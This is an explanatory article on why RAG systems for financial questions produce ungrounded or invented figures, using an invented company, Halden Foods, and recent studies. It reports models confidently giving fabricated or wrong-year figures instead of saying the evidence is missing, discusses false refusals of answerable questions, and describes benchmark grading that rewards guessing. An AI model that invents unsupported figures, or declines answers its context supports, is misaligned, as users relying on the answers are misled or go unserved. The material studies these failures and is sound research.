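# Invented and ungrounded answers to financial questions when retrieved documents are incomplete

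## What makes an answer to a financial question grounded?

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to write by predicting which words are likely to come next. Banks, investors and their customers now use these models to answer financial questions, such as how a company's revenue changed last quarter or what a loan contract says about early repayment. Training gives a model a lot of general knowledge, called its parametric memory, but this memory ends at some date, is unreliable on exact figures, and contains nothing from private documents. Financial systems therefore usually search a collection of documents first and give the model the passages that look relevant. This method is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). In *K-FinHallu*, Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe it as the standard architecture for AI in finance.

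RAG reduces invented answers, but a model can still state a figure that appears in none of the retrieved documents, or one that belongs to another year, and the sentence will read like a correct one. Cho and colleagues call a statement a hallucination if it contradicts the retrieved documents or has no support in them. An answer is grounded if the retrieved documents support it. This is a narrower property than being correct, and it doesn't determine what a model should do when the documents lack the information needed to answer the question.

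### From document to answer

In *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) built a RAG system on the pattern common in industry. Its five stages split the documents, index the pieces, search them, rerank the results and generate the answer.

An annual report is too long to search as one block, so software divides it into passages (many papers call them chunks) before anyone asks a question. *FinVeriQA* (Rajpurohit, Phan and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype for US company filings that splits each filing by its numbered sections and then into passages of about 220 words, merging any passage under 30 words with its neighbour. It leaves out tables because it is designed to take its numbers from a separate database. *FinSAgent* (2026), a system for the same kind of filing, keeps the tables and uses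 a model to write a short summary of each one. It searches the summaries and retrieves the full table when its summary matches.

To index the passages, an embedding model turns each one into a vector, which is a list of numbers (384 in FinVeriQA). Passages with similar meanings get vectors that are close together. Many systems also keep a keyword index, which matches exact terms that the vectors can fail to distinguish.

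When a question arrives, the same embedding model turns it into a vector too. With $E(q)$ for the question's vector and $E(c)$ for a passage's, the usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\text{similarity}(q,c)=\frac{E(q)\cdot E(c)}{\lVert E(q)\rVert\,\lVert E(c)\rVert}$$

The system ranks the passages by this score and keeps the first *k*. *Decomposing Retrieval Failures in RAG for Long-Document Financial Question Answering* (2026) sets up its vector search this way. FinVeriQA first selects the right company, its latest filing and the relevant section. If that section is short enough, it skips the search and passes on the whole section. Otherwise, it merges the vector and keyword rankings by default. An optional reranker, a slower model that reads the question and a passage together, then re-sorts the top 30.

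The remaining passages, called the retrieved context, go into the prompt, the text the model receives, along with the question and some instructions. The model receives nothing else from the documents, so it misses any figure that appears only in a passage ranked below the cut-off, even just below it. FinVeriQA instructs the model to use only the supplied facts, cite them, copy numbers exactly, write three to six sentences and give no advice, but nothing guarantees that the model will follow these instructions.

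### What the system reads

For companies listed in the United States, most of the material comes from filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). *How to Read a 10-K/10-Q*, a guide from the SEC's investor education office, explains the two main forms. The 10-K is the annual report. Its sections, called Items, follow a set order, with risk factors in Item 1A, management's discussion of the results in Item 7, and independently audited financial statements in Item 8. Companies file the 10-Q, a shorter report, after each of the first three quarters. They don't file one for the fourth, so answering a question about that quarter alone requires another document or subtracting the total for the first three quarters from the annual figure.

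The SEC's *Semiannual Reporting* (2026) would let companies file a half-yearly Form 10-S instead of quarterly 10-Qs. It was still a proposal in late November 2026, when Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) described the objections of a group of professors who think it overstates the benefits. If a company chose to do so, the newest interim report available to a system could be several months older than it would be today.

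Form 8-K covers significant events between the periodic reports, and most disclosures on it are due within four business days. Companies also use it to report quarterly results, with the press release attached as an exhibit. Transcripts of earnings calls record executives discussing the results and taking analysts' questions, often in rounded numbers. Consumer finance documents include product terms, lending rules and guidance from regulators. Cho and colleagues drew their test documents from South Korea's Financial Supervisory Service and the Korea Consumer Agency. In those documents, the answer is often a condition in a rule rather than a figure in a table.

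A number taken from any of these documents can't be interpreted without its company, period, unit and definition. XBRL International, which maintains a widely used standard for digital business reports, defines a "fact" as a value reported against a concept, such as profit or assets, and tied to an entity, a period and a unit. The SEC's *Inline XBRL* describes the version that US companies use, in which a filing looks like an ordinary report but each tagged figure also carries its definition and reporting period in machine-readable form. Domestic companies must tag the financial statements in their 10-Ks and 10-Qs this way. In an 8-K, they only have to tag the cover page and certain revised statements, so the figures in an earnings press release generally have no tags. A RAG system that converts a filing to plain text before splitting it up loses the tags unless it stores them separately.

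Differing definitions of financial measures also cause problems. Companies may publish measures that depart from Generally Accepted Accounting Principles (GAAP), the standard US rules, provided they show how these differ from the closest GAAP measure. A single press release can list "operating income" and "adjusted operating income" a few lines apart with different values.

A check that only matches numbers can pass an answer about the wrong company, as happened with a prototype built by Rajpurohit and colleagues. Asked how NVIDIA's revenue and margins had changed in the last quarter, the prototype gave figures for AMD, a rival chipmaker, under NVIDIA's name because one component was still reading a bundled sample file. A program then checked every number in the draft against a set of computed notes, found them all, and passed the answer. The sample note in their paper gives an item, a period,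 an amount and a growth rate, but no company. By contrast, the checker in *FinGround* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) extracts the value, unit, period and entity from a numerical claim and matches them against the cells of a table.

### A worked example: Halden Foods

Halden Foods and its figures are invented. A user asks a RAG system for Halden's operating margin in fiscal 2025. Operating margin is operating income (the profit from ordinary business, before interest and tax) divided by revenue, so the answer requires both figures for that year.

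The search returns one passage with Halden's 2025 revenue, 4,200 million dollars, and another with its 2024 operating income, 462 million dollars. It does not return the passage with the 2025 operating income, 378 million dollars. The model divides 462 by 4,200 and answers 11 percent. The true operating margin for 2025 is 378 divided by 4,200, or 9 percent.

Both inputs are genuine Halden figures and the division is correct, but the figures come from different years, so the result is not the margin for either year. It also hides an 18 percent fall in operating income between the two years. Leung and colleagues recorded similar arithmetic in a real test run. When asked for a company's total liabilities at the end of 2019, the model started from 150 million dollars, subtracted an acquisition, a financing and an investment, added a restructuring and arrived at 85 million. The correct response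 was that the documents did not give the answer.

### Grounded is not the same as true

An answer is grounded if the retrieved context supports it, whether or not the answer is true. Grounded and ungrounded answers can each be true or false, and small changes to the Halden case produce all four combinations (amounts in millions of dollars).

| | What the search returned | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded and true | 2025 revenue of 4,200 and 2025 operating income of 378 | 9 percent |
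| Grounded but false | 2025 revenue of 4,200 and a preliminary 2025 operating income of 399, which Halden later corrected to 378 | 9.5 percent |
| True but ungrounded | 2025 revenue of 4,200 and 2024 operating income of 462 | 9 percent, from parametric memory |
| Ungrounded and false | 2025 revenue of 4,200 and 2024 operating income of 462 | 11 percent |

As the preliminary figure shows, a grounded answer can only be as accurate as the document it relies on. A company's chief executive and chief financial officer must certify its 10-K and 10-Q, but *How to Read a 10-K/10-Q* warns that the SEC "does not vouch for the accuracy" of either.

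The remembered 9 percent is harder to judge because it looks like a success. *Teaching Nemotron Greek* (2026), which tests question answering on specialist documents in Greek, scores faithfulness to the context separately from correctness, because a correctness score alone cannot identify a model that recites a fact from memory instead of using one it read. To the person asking about Halden, a remembered 9 percent looks the same as an invented 11 percent, and no passage supports either.

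*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) draws the same distinction between hallucination and what it calls factuality, and illustrates it with the Olympics. In one example, a model reads a document claiming that the 2024 Summer Games took place on Mars. If the model is asked where the document places the Games and answers Paris, the answer is a hallucination because it contradicts the source, even though the Games did take place in Paris. In another, a model whose training ended in September 2023 names Tokyo as the latest Summer Games. That answer was false by the end of 2024, but *HalluLens* does not count it as a hallucination because it agreed with everything the model had learned.

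They measure some hallucinations against the training data, whereas Cho and colleagues use only the dialogue and the retrieved passages. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) is looser in another way, accepting any verifiable outside reference as grounds for a claim. By that definition, the remembered 9 percent would count as grounded, since Halden's 10-K confirms it. For a RAG system, the strict definition, which accepts only the retrieved context, is the useful one because that context is the only evidence the system can show its user.

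### When the context is sufficient

The 11 percent went wrong before the model wrote anything, because the retrieved context could not yield the answer. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) formally defines when a context is sufficient. A question *Q* and context *C* have sufficient context if and only if some answer *A′* is a plausible answer to *Q* given the information in *C*.

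"Plausible" means only that *A′* is the right kind of answer, such as a place for a question about a birthplace or a percentage for a question about a margin. The condition "given the information in *C*" is stricter. Joren and colleagues require the context to contain everything needed for a definitive answer, and they class it as insufficient if the information is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory. Eleven percent is a believable margin for a food company, but nothing in Halden's retrieved context shows that it is the margin for 2025.

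Under this definition, a model may combine facts but may not supply missing links between them. It can conclude that Bob comes from New York if it knows that Alice is his mother and that all her children were born there, but not if it knows only that his mother comes from New York. Similarly, a model may divide one retrieved figure by another, but it may not use 2024 operating income in place of the 2025 figure. The definition also covers ambiguous questions. If Halden also published an adjusted operating income, the question would have two defensible answers, and the context would be sufficient only if it made clear which answer belonged to which meaning of "operating margin".

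This test doesn't require knowing the right answer, so it can be used in a live system, where the right answer is never available. However, sufficient context can contain a wrong answer. The preliminary operating income of 399 million makes Halden's context sufficient, but the 9.5 percent that follows from it is false.

Entailment, a more familiar test in language research, checks whether the context supports the claim that a particular answer *A* answers *Q*. If the context entails an answer, it is sufficient. The reverse does not hold, because the context with the preliminary figure is sufficient but does not entail the true answer of 9 percent. Software can test sufficiency as soon as the search ends, but it can test entailment only once there is an answer.

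### Answering and declining

A model should answer when its context is sufficient, though it may still misread a figure or make an arithmetic error. Declining in that case is a false refusal. When the context is insufficient, the model should decline, which researchers also call abstention, and answering is a false acceptance. The 11 percent answer in the Halden example is a false acceptance. If the search had returned the 378 million figure and the model had still replied that the 2025 operating income was unavailable, that would have been a false refusal.

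A correct answer can still be a false acceptance. To create examples, Cho and colleagues keep a good answer but replace its supporting passages with ones on a similar subject that lack the evidence. The unchanged answer then counts as a failure because the passages no longer support it. Under Joren and colleagues' more lenient ideal, the model answers correctly if the context and its parametric memory together are enough, and otherwise abstains or asks for more information. The stricter rule suits finance better because a remembered figure has no source page to check it against and may predate a correction.

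Whether information counts as missing depends on whether an answer is checked against the retrieved passages or the whole document collection. Leung and colleagues judge abstention against the whole collection. In one of their cases, a company had introduced an online booking platform, but splitting the document into passages cut out the sentence that named it, and the system replied that the platform "is not specified". That reply is accurate given the retrieved context, but it counts as a failure because the collection does name the platform, even though the splitting caused the error. A worse error is to treat the absence of information as a fact. When asked how much a firm called Green Fields had raised in December 2018, the same system answered that the firm had raised nothing, although it had only passages about 2018 and none about fundraising.

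Any test of a system has to count both kinds of error. *Teaching Nemotron Greek* measures how often a model declines the unanswerable questions and, separately, how often it declines the answerable ones, because a model that always refuses would get a perfect score on the first measure and one that never refuses would get a perfect score on the second. (Much writing on AI uses "refusal" for turning down harmful requests, which is a different matter.)

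### Contradicted or merely unsupported

Individual statements in an answer can fail by contradicting the retrieved evidence or by being unverifiable, which means that the evidence has no bearing on them. Guo and colleagues' checker labels each claim as supported, contradicted, or unverifiable. They don't count unverifiable claims as supported by default, arguing that this would confuse a lack of evidence with agreement. Cho and colleagues also separate contradictory statements from unverifiable ones, but they apply both labels only where the context could have answered the question. They would classify Halden's 11 percent as false acceptance, while a checker like Guo and colleagues' should label it unverifiable. Figures from the two studies therefore measure slightly different things.

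Suppose the model had written that Halden's operating income in 2024 was 426 million dollars. The retrieved passage gives 462 million, so anyone who compares the two will see the contradiction. The 11 percent doesn't contradict any retrieved passage, because none of them gives an operating income or a margin for 2025. The search missed the passage that would show the error.

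## How does the needed evidence fail to reach the model, and which repairs help?

The passage with Halden's 2025 operating income was in the company's annual report, but the search did not return it. Software may have separated the figure from its column heading when it cut the report into passages. Or the search may have returned a similar passage from another year instead, or ranked the correct passage just below the cut-off. Each cause needs a different repair. Most tests of these repairs count correct answers or retrieved passages, and few count invented answers, so a system can improve on the published measures and still make up figures.

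### Tables separated from their headings

In Halden's income statement, one row gives operating income as 378 and 462. The column headings give the years, 2025 and 2024, and a line above the table gives the unit, millions of dollars. If the software splits the document between the headings and the row, the passage containing the row has no years or unit. The search is then less likely to retrieve that passage for a question about 2025. If the model does receive the passage, it has to guess which number belongs to which year.

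Tamang, Vyas and Hazarika (2026), in *Beyond Top-K*, measured this damage in the 780-page accounts of the Indian state of Gujarat, where table rows make up 86.8 percent of the non-empty lines. Some amounts are in lakh (100,000 rupees) and others in crore (10 million rupees), so assuming the wrong unit gives an error of a factor of 100. The heading that gives the unit is a median of 13 lines above the figure, and in one case 143 lines. When they cut the text into passages of 800 characters, 67.4 percent of the passages with numeric table rows contained no unit and 73.8 percent contained no fiscal year. At 2,000 characters, the shares were still 18.0 and 45.9 percent.

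One repair is to copy the headings into every passage. Tamang and colleagues wrote software that searches up to 200 preceding lines for the unit and the year and puts both at the top of the passage. With 2,000-character passages, this cut the share without a unit to 0.3 percent. But 28.9 percent still had no year, and changing the passage size made almost no difference, because the accounts sometimes give the year once for a table that runs over many pages.

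Other systems treat tables separately from prose. Shu, Liu and Xie (2026), in *Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Financial Document Question Answering*, store each table row with its column headings. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026) describes a system for corporate lending decisions that extracts single rows from simple tables but keeps a table whole if it has merged cells or several levels of headings. The system also stores the document name and page so that a person can check the original.

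Some damage happens earlier, when software converts a PDF to text. One statement in the Gujarat accounts shows an interest rate of 11.00 percent, but the converted text has "1100" in one cell and the decimal point in the cell below. Even a perfect search would therefore return a rate 100 times too high. Tamang and colleagues found conversion damage in 3.0 percent of numeric rows, though only 0.09 percent had an error of magnitude. *CLAIR-Fin* (2026) works around the problem by turning every page into an image and using a model that can read images to extract the tables. Conversion can also lose a whole section. An early version of Rajpurohit and colleagues' extractor took NVIDIA's risk factors from the table of contents, so it stored 40 characters instead of 114,916.

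Tamang and colleagues also tried leaving the document uncut. They gave a model tools to search for words, view an outline and read any range of lines, so that it could read upwards from a figure to its heading. A model set up to choose its own next step in this way is called an agent. The agent answered 58.8 percent of 51 questions about the accounts correctly. Ordinary vector search answered 15.7 percent correctly, rising to 35.3 percent with the best passage size and number of passages. BM25, a standard formula that ranks passages by the words they share with the question, did about as well as the agent, with no statistically significant difference. The result is therefore evidence against vector search on this document, but only weak evidence for agents. The accuracy figures do not separate invented answers from other wrong ones.

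### The same wording in other companies and years

Companies reuse much of the language in their filings. Halden's paragraph on wheat prices might change by only a few words between 2024 and 2025, and its competitors might publish very similar paragraphs. A passage's vector mostly reflects its topic and carries little information about which company wrote it or when.

*Beyond Similarity Search* (Amin, 2026) indexed 508,714 passages from the risk-factor sections of 5,210 companies. One test question asked what manufacturing and supply-chain risks Moderna, a vaccine maker, had disclosed. The top eight passages all discussed supply-chain risk, but none came from Moderna. They came from Entegris, Hayward Holdings, Open Text, Arrowhead Pharmaceuticals and NVIDIA. The same question had succeeded when the index held only one month of filings, so a trial on a small collection can hide this problem.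 Amin used a small embedding model and passages longer than it could read in full, which may have made the failure worse.

One repair is to include the company and year in what the system indexes. Yousuf, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Utilizing Metadata for Better Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, using RAGMATE-10K, a set of 25 annual reports from five technology companies, cut into 4,490 passages. They asked 120 questions, half general and half more detailed. With only the plain text indexed, the top five results included a passage that supported the reference answer for 33.3 percent of the general questions and 31.7 percent of the detailed ones. The top five included at least one passage from the right company and year for 78.3 and 75.0 percent, so the search often found the right filing but missed the passage that supported the answer.

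The simplest version of the repair writes the company, form, section and year at the start of each passage before computing its vector. This raised the two shares to 55.0 and 65.0 percent. Another version computes one vector for the text and one for these labels, scales both to length one, and blends them:

$$e=\frac{\alpha\,e_{\text{text}}+(1-\alpha)\,e_{\text{labels}}}{\lVert \alpha\,e_{\text{text}}+(1-\alpha)\,e_{\text{labels}}\rVert}$$

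With equal weights (α = 0.5), the shares were 63.3 and 60.0 percent. Blending makes maintenance easier, since correcting a label doesn't require a new vector for the text. The two versions differ by only three to five questions. The labels also greatly improved retrieval with a second embedding model, and the company and year mattered much more than the section title. Yousuf and colleagues measured only retrieval, so their results don't show whether a model would have invented fewer answers. Even with labels, more than a third of the questions had no supporting passage in the top five.

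A stricter repair is to identify the company first and search only its documents, as the prototype from Rajpurohit and colleagues does. Amin expects that such a filter would very likely have prevented the error on the Moderna question. But if the system identifies the wrong company, the filter excludes every correct passage.

### Questions worded unlike the filing

Someone might ask how much Halden "keeps from each dollar of sales", while the filing uses "operating income" and "net revenue". A keyword search finds few words shared by the question and the filing. A vector search may return net income or gross profit, which are close in meaning but different amounts.

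Shu and colleagues describe a question of this kind about the change in a company's provision for income taxes from 2018 to 2019. The search found the 2019 figure, 142 million dollars, in the income statement. For 2018, it returned 128 million from a note on "income tax expense", which reflected a different accounting treatment. The model calculated a rise of 10.94 percent. A second, more specific search found the matching 2018 figure, 135 million, and the calculated rise fell to 5.19 percent.

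One repair is to have a model rewrite the question before the search. *Enhancing Financial Report Question-Answering* (Cheng, Lai and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to replace vague terms, correct typing errors and pick out keywords. Every version of the system included this step, so the results don't show how much the rewriting helps. Yousuf and colleagues tested a narrower kind of rewriting that adds the company, year and section to the question. The share of detailed questions with a supporting passage in the top five results rose from 31.7 to 38.6 percent with one embedding model but fell from 33.3 to 26.3 percent with the other.

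Another repair is to train the embedding model on the mistakes it is likely to make. Shu and colleagues collected 26,879 pairs of questions and misleading passages, such as passages about the right company and year but the wrong measure. Training raised recall at 5, which they define as the share of needed passages found among the first five results, from 72.6 to 82.3 percent. Recall was 77.6 percent when they left out the wrong-measure examples and 79.2 percent when they left out the wrong-period examples. In their collection, confusing similar measures seems to have been at least as serious a problem as confusing years.

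### Evidence spread over several passages or filings

Halden's margin requires two figures, which may be in two passages. A comparison of five food companies requires at least five. Suppose that the search finds each of the five with probability 0.8, and that each success is independent of the others. The chance of finding all five is

$$0.8^5\approx 0.33$$

or 33 percent. For all five to arrive 80 percent of the time, the search would have to find each one with a probability of about 0.96.

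The 33 percent figure assumes that the passages are retrieved independently, which is only approximately true. If the question uses an unusual term, or the software has damaged every income statement in the same way, the search is likely to miss several passages together. The misses are then concentrated in fewer questions, so all five passages arrive more than 33 percent of the time. A limit on the number of passages can have the opposite effect. If a system passes on only four, all five can never arrive, even if each has an 80 percent chance of being included. The 80 percent chance for each passage is therefore consistent with anything from a 0 to an 80 percent chance that all five arrive.

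Leung and colleagues give the example of a question about large-scale financing by Vanguard Media Group in 2019 and by Energex in 2021. The top-ranked passages were all about the same company. The answer listed Vanguard's purchase of a film studio for 200 million dollars as financing, when Vanguard had actually raised 100 million dollars in capital.

Sometimes no single passage contains the answer, so better search ranking can't find one. Amin asked for the subsidiaries and cybersecurity risks of every company where a particular person was a director or officer. The person's role was in an insider-ownership filing, the subsidiaries in an exhibit, and the risks in the main text of the annual report. In the hardest case, the person's surname appeared in none of the 5,210 risk-factor sections. Amin's repair was a knowledge graph, a database that links people and companies and records the number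 of the filing that supports each link. The system follows the links from the person to the companies, then fetches the relevant text.

On 20 questions, each asked three times, the graph system passed 50 of 60 attempts, a system in which the model wrote queries for an ordinary database passed 36, and vector search passed 9. The graph system did badly on questions that required counting across all companies, but the database system passed every attempt at these.

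Repeated search is a more general repair. Shu and colleagues built an agent that splits a question into parts, searches for each one, drafts an answer and checks whether the evidence is complete. If it isn't, the agent writes more specific searches and tries again, up to three rounds in total. They report that recall at 5 rose from 69.7 percent after the first round to 82.3 percent after the third. They also give 82.3 percent as the result of training the embedding model, so it is unclear how much the extra rounds added.

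Accuracy also rose. On 1,147 questions from FinQA, a widely used set based on company earnings reports, a single search answered 57.8 percent correctly, a plain version of repeated search 67.8 percent, and the full agent 76.8 percent. Part of the gain came from better arithmetic rather than better evidence. The agent writes a short program for each calculation, and arithmetic errors fell from 208 in the baseline to 25. Errors on questions that needed several tables barely changed, from 76 to 77. On one such question, the agent found the revenue of a company's Asia-Pacific segment but divided it by the wrong total, 4,892 million dollars instead of 4,731 million. Its check accepted the answer because both totals were plausible.

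Shu and colleagues did not count invented answers separately. Their agent also cannot decline to answer, so it returns its latest answer even if the check still fails after the third round.

### The right passage ranked too low

The search might rank the passage with Halden's 378 million twelfth when the model receives only the first ten passages. A reranker can move it into the top ten.

Cheng and colleagues tested a reranker on 1,500 questions from FinDER, a dataset that imitates the short, jargon-filled queries of financial analysts. Their document collection held the annual reports of the companies in the S&P 500 stock index. A model graded the answers from 1 to 10. Adding the reranker raised the share of answers scoring at least 8 (basically correct) from 33.5 to 49.0 percent and lowered the share scoring 1 (completely incorrect or unrelated) from 35.3 to 22.5 percent.

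The reranker also dropped low-scoring passages, usually leaving five to ten, while the version without it always sent ten. Some of the gain may therefore come from removing distracting text. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 both wrote and graded the answers. A grade of 1 does not distinguish an invented figure from a misreading or an irrelevant reply, so the drop does not show that hallucinations fell. The reranker received only the first 30 results, so it could not recover a passage outside them.

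### Old and restated documents

The passage with Halden's preliminary operating income of 399 million dollars and the one with the corrected 378 million may be identical except for the number, so they match the question equally well. The similarity score does not depend on which one is newer.

Rajpurohit and colleagues restrict the search to a company's latest filing and, when two passages are duplicates, keep the newer one. This suits questions about the present, but a question about 2022 may need the filing for that year or a later one, because annual reports repeat earlier years' figures for comparison and may revise them. A system therefore has to store both the period a figure describes and the date the company filed it. The labels in Yousuf and colleagues' data include both, although their tests did not isolate the effect of the filing date.

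Cleaning up a collection can remove evidence the model needs. *FinSAgent* removes passages whose vectors are nearly identical. If a preliminary sentence and its correction differ by one number, this step could delete the correction unless the software also compares filing dates.

### A test on 2,472 filings

In *Fin-RATE*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) show how these causes combine. They collected 2,472 SEC filings from 43 companies, dated 2020 to 2025, and wrote 7,500 questions, divided equally among three tasks: using details from one passage, comparing companies, and following one company over several years. They tested 17 models with the needed passages supplied ("gold context"), then tested four models with passages from a search. Three of the 17 models, including GPT-5, also served as judges, so they helped grade their own answers. Their combined judgments, weighted to agree with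 human graders, classed each answer as correct, partly correct, incorrect or a failure (off-topic, irrelevant or empty). Only complete answers without factual errors counted as correct.

| | Details from one passage | Comparing companies | One company over several years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of passages needed | 1.0 | 5.6 | 3.0 |
| Best recall at 10 | 44.8% | 9.7% | 44.3% |
| GPT-5 with web search, needed passages supplied | 43.0% correct | 43.6% correct | 43.5% correct |
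| GPT-5, five passages from the best search for each task | 26.2% correct | 10.8% correct | 18.8% correct |
| Human experts | 92.4% correct | 82.7% correct | 85.9% correct |

With retrieved passages, no model reached 27 percent on any task. GPT-5, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since overtaken, had the best results. When given the needed passage, the finance model Fin-R1 answered 57.5 percent of the single-passage questions correctly, the highest score of any model. With retrieved passages, its score fell furthest, to at most 10.8 percent.

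The size of the drop is uncertain. The tests with retrieved passages used only 500 questions per task, compared with 2,500 for the others. For the two tasks that combine passages, the tests with retrieved passages included only questions that needed five passages or fewer, which should have made them easier. GPT-5 could also search the web in the runs with the needed passages, which may account for some of the difference.

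The recall figures also need care because not all of them match their stated definition. Jiang and colleagues define recall at *k* as the share of questions for which any needed passage appears among the first *k* results. Under that definition, recall at 1 must equal the share of first results that are needed passages. The two numbers match for single-passage questions, but for company comparisons, keyword search has a recall at 1 of 0.73 percent, while 3.08 percent of its first results are needed passages. The published figures instead fit the average share of a question's needed passages that the search found.

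The search models were also weak. Jiang and colleagues chose the most downloaded general and financial embedding models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The general one, MiniLM, has only 22.7 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Amin, who used the same model, notes that it accepts at most 256 word-pieces. The passages in this test average 2,649 words, so unless the software split them further, a typical vector represented no more than the first tenth of its passage. Better search models might do much better, so these results don't show the best that current systems can achieve.

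Jiang and colleagues sort the search failures into three types. Suppose the question compares Halden's margin with a competitor's:

- In missing evidence, the search returns none of the needed passages, so the model sees neither company's income statement.
- In a sorting failure, a needed passage is among the results but below third place.
- In distractor evidence, a needed passage is in the top three but makes up no more than a fifth of the five passages the model receives. Halden's income statement might arrive with four pages on wheat prices.

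Missing evidence affected 75.44 percent of the company comparisons. In 57.6 percent of the questions about several companies, the search failed to cover all of them, so the model had to compare companies with evidence on only some. Ranking problems were more common in questions about several years, where 7.64 percent were sorting failures and 4.96 percent had distractor evidence, often because similar paragraphs from other years ranked above the right one.

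Hybrid search, which combines keyword and vector search, is often recommended, but here it made the results worse. On single-passage questions, recall at 10 was 41.2 percent for keyword search, 27.4 percent for vector search with the financial model and 17.2 percent for hybrid search. Hybrid search also came last on company comparisons and fell between the other two on questions about several years. The keyword and vector searches returned almost entirely different passages. Of the distinct passages in their top results, both searches found only 4 percent for single-passage questions, 1 percent for company comparisons and 6 percent for questions about several years. The system added the two scores with equal weight, and Jiang and colleagues conclude that this mixed incompatible rankings and pushed good results from each search down the list.

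On FinQA, Shu and colleagues found that hybrid search led to more correct answers than either keyword search or a general vector search alone, weighting the vector score 0.7 and the keyword score 0.3. Cheng and colleagues combine ranks instead of scores, giving a passage 1/(60 + rank) from each list that contains it. Recall alone does not predict how well a model will answer. In Jiang and colleagues' test, GPT-5's best result on questions about several years came from hybrid search with a reranker, although keyword search with a reranker had higher recall.

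Jiang and colleagues looked for invented content, but their detailed analysis covers runs in which the models had all the needed passages. Even in those runs, they counted 22,885 cases in company comparisons where at least one of three judges found that an answer gave a company an attribute the evidence contradicted or lacked. One example concerns the current ratio, which is current assets divided by current liabilities. The model extracted neither figure from the balance sheet and instead made up ratios that reversed the true year-to-year change. Jiang and colleagues present this as a failure to read the balance sheet, so a better search would not necessarily have prevented it.

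The published results for the runs with retrieved passages give only broad labels, so an answer marked incorrect may contain an invented figure or a misread one. With the best search for company comparisons, GPT-5's 500 answers were 54 correct, 198 partly correct, 247 incorrect and 1 failure, meaning an off-topic, irrelevant or empty answer. Failures were this rare even though the search usually missed all the needed evidence.

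### Avoiding the search for passages

The main figures in financial statements also exist as structured data, so a system can request them directly. In *Bypassing Document Ingestion*, Mansouri, Pilla and colleagues (2026) connected GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to the London Stock Exchange Group's data service. The model could call tools that return, for example, a company's income statement for a given period. If the service covered Halden, one call would return its 2025 revenue and operating income together, with no table for software to split.

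The system correctly answered 69.7 percent of the 990 FinDER questions about financial analysis. It scored 80.4 percent on multi-step calculations, but that figure excludes questions for which the service returned no relevant data. It scored 50 percent on the other 4,713 questions, many of which depend on explanations in the text of a filing.

Mansouri and colleagues also measured groundedness by having a model judge how closely each answer followed the retrieved data. The average score was 90.4 percent for financial analysis and 69.7 percent for the rest. Groundedness is a closer measure of invention than accuracy is, but an average doesn't show how many answers contained an unsupported figure.

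Mansouri and colleagues' results on the other questions suggest that correct answers often lacked support. For 4,077 of the 4,713, the judge gave the retrieved data a low relevance score. The figures imply that the system still answered about 50 percent of these correctly, slightly more than the 47.6 percent it achieved when the data were relevant. Some of those answers may have been true but ungrounded. But when the researchers removed the tools in a few small tests, the model refused to answer instead of relying on memory. GPT-4o mini also served as the judge, and a lenient judge would produce the same pattern.

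Another option is to put the whole document in the prompt, so that nothing in it is left out, though evidence in other filings can still be missing. Shu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3 answered 53.3 percent of the FinQA questions correctly with the full document and 57.8 percent with five retrieved passages. Newer models may handle long prompts better. The runs in which Jiang and colleagues supplied all the evidence also tested long prompts. The text for a company comparison averaged about 43,700 words, and the best model answered fewer than half of those questions correctly. Shu and colleagues measured only accuracy for the whole-document prompt, so their comparison doesn't show whether it led to more or fewer invented answers.

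### Whether better retrieval reduces invention

Amin counted false statements separately from refusals and from answers without a valid citation. Vector search passed few attempts, but it refused 39 out of 60 and made no statements scored as false. The ordinary database system made six false statements, all of which confused different people with the same surname. The number had risen after Amin gave the model a better description of the database and it began answering questions it had previously refused, sometimes wrongly.

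The graph system made no false statements by this count, which covers only answers that name a specific wrong company or cite a wrong filing. When asked for the most common place of incorporation among all subsidiaries, it correctly named Delaware but gave the number as 2,415, the figure for a single company, when the true total was 62,504. Under Amin's scoring, this was an ordinary failure rather than a false statement.

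Leung and colleagues tested a repair that cut documents at sentence boundaries instead of at fixed lengths, retrieved more passages, and sent more of them to the model. On 3,108 questions about finance, law and medicine, the number of wrong answers fell from 832 to 534, but the number with fabricated content rose from 34 to 53. A model labeled the errors, and it agreed with human annotators on the type of error only 40.3 percent of the time, so the increase in fabrication may not be real.

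The labelling method alone could also produce such an increase. It attributes an error to the model only if the model received enough of the evidence, and otherwise to an earlier stage. More questions met that condition after the repair, so some inventions previously labelled as search failures would now count as fabricated content. The repair removed more than a third of the errors, but with no measured fall in invention.

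## Why does a model invent a figure when the evidence is missing?

The missing passage explains why the model couldn't give Halden's true operating margin, but not why it answered 11 percent instead of reporting that it had no operating income figure for 2025. Researchers have traced answers like this to how developers grade and train models, the retrieved text, figures retained from training, and output formats that don't allow "not found" as an answer. Several of these causes can contribute to the same answer, and few experiments separate them.

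### Grading that rewards guessing

Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this grading leads models to keep guessing, much as an exam with no penalty for errors encourages students to fill in every blank.

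Let *p* be the probability that the model's best answer is correct. The expected score for giving that answer is

$$p\cdot 1+(1-p)\cdot 0=p$$

Declining scores 0, so answering scores higher on average whenever *p* is above 0. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that Halden's margin for 2025 was 11 percent. Guessing 11 percent then scores 0.05 points on average, while the honest answer, "the 2025 operating income is missing," scores 0.

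A penalty for errors changes this. Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold *t* and taking off *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. The expected score for answering becomes

$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 0.9, the penalty is 0.9/0.1, or 9 points. A model that is 95 percent likely to be right can expect 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points, so it should answer. At 80 percent it can expect 0.80 − 0.20 × 9 = −1 point, so it should decline. The guess about Halden would cost 8.5 points on average.

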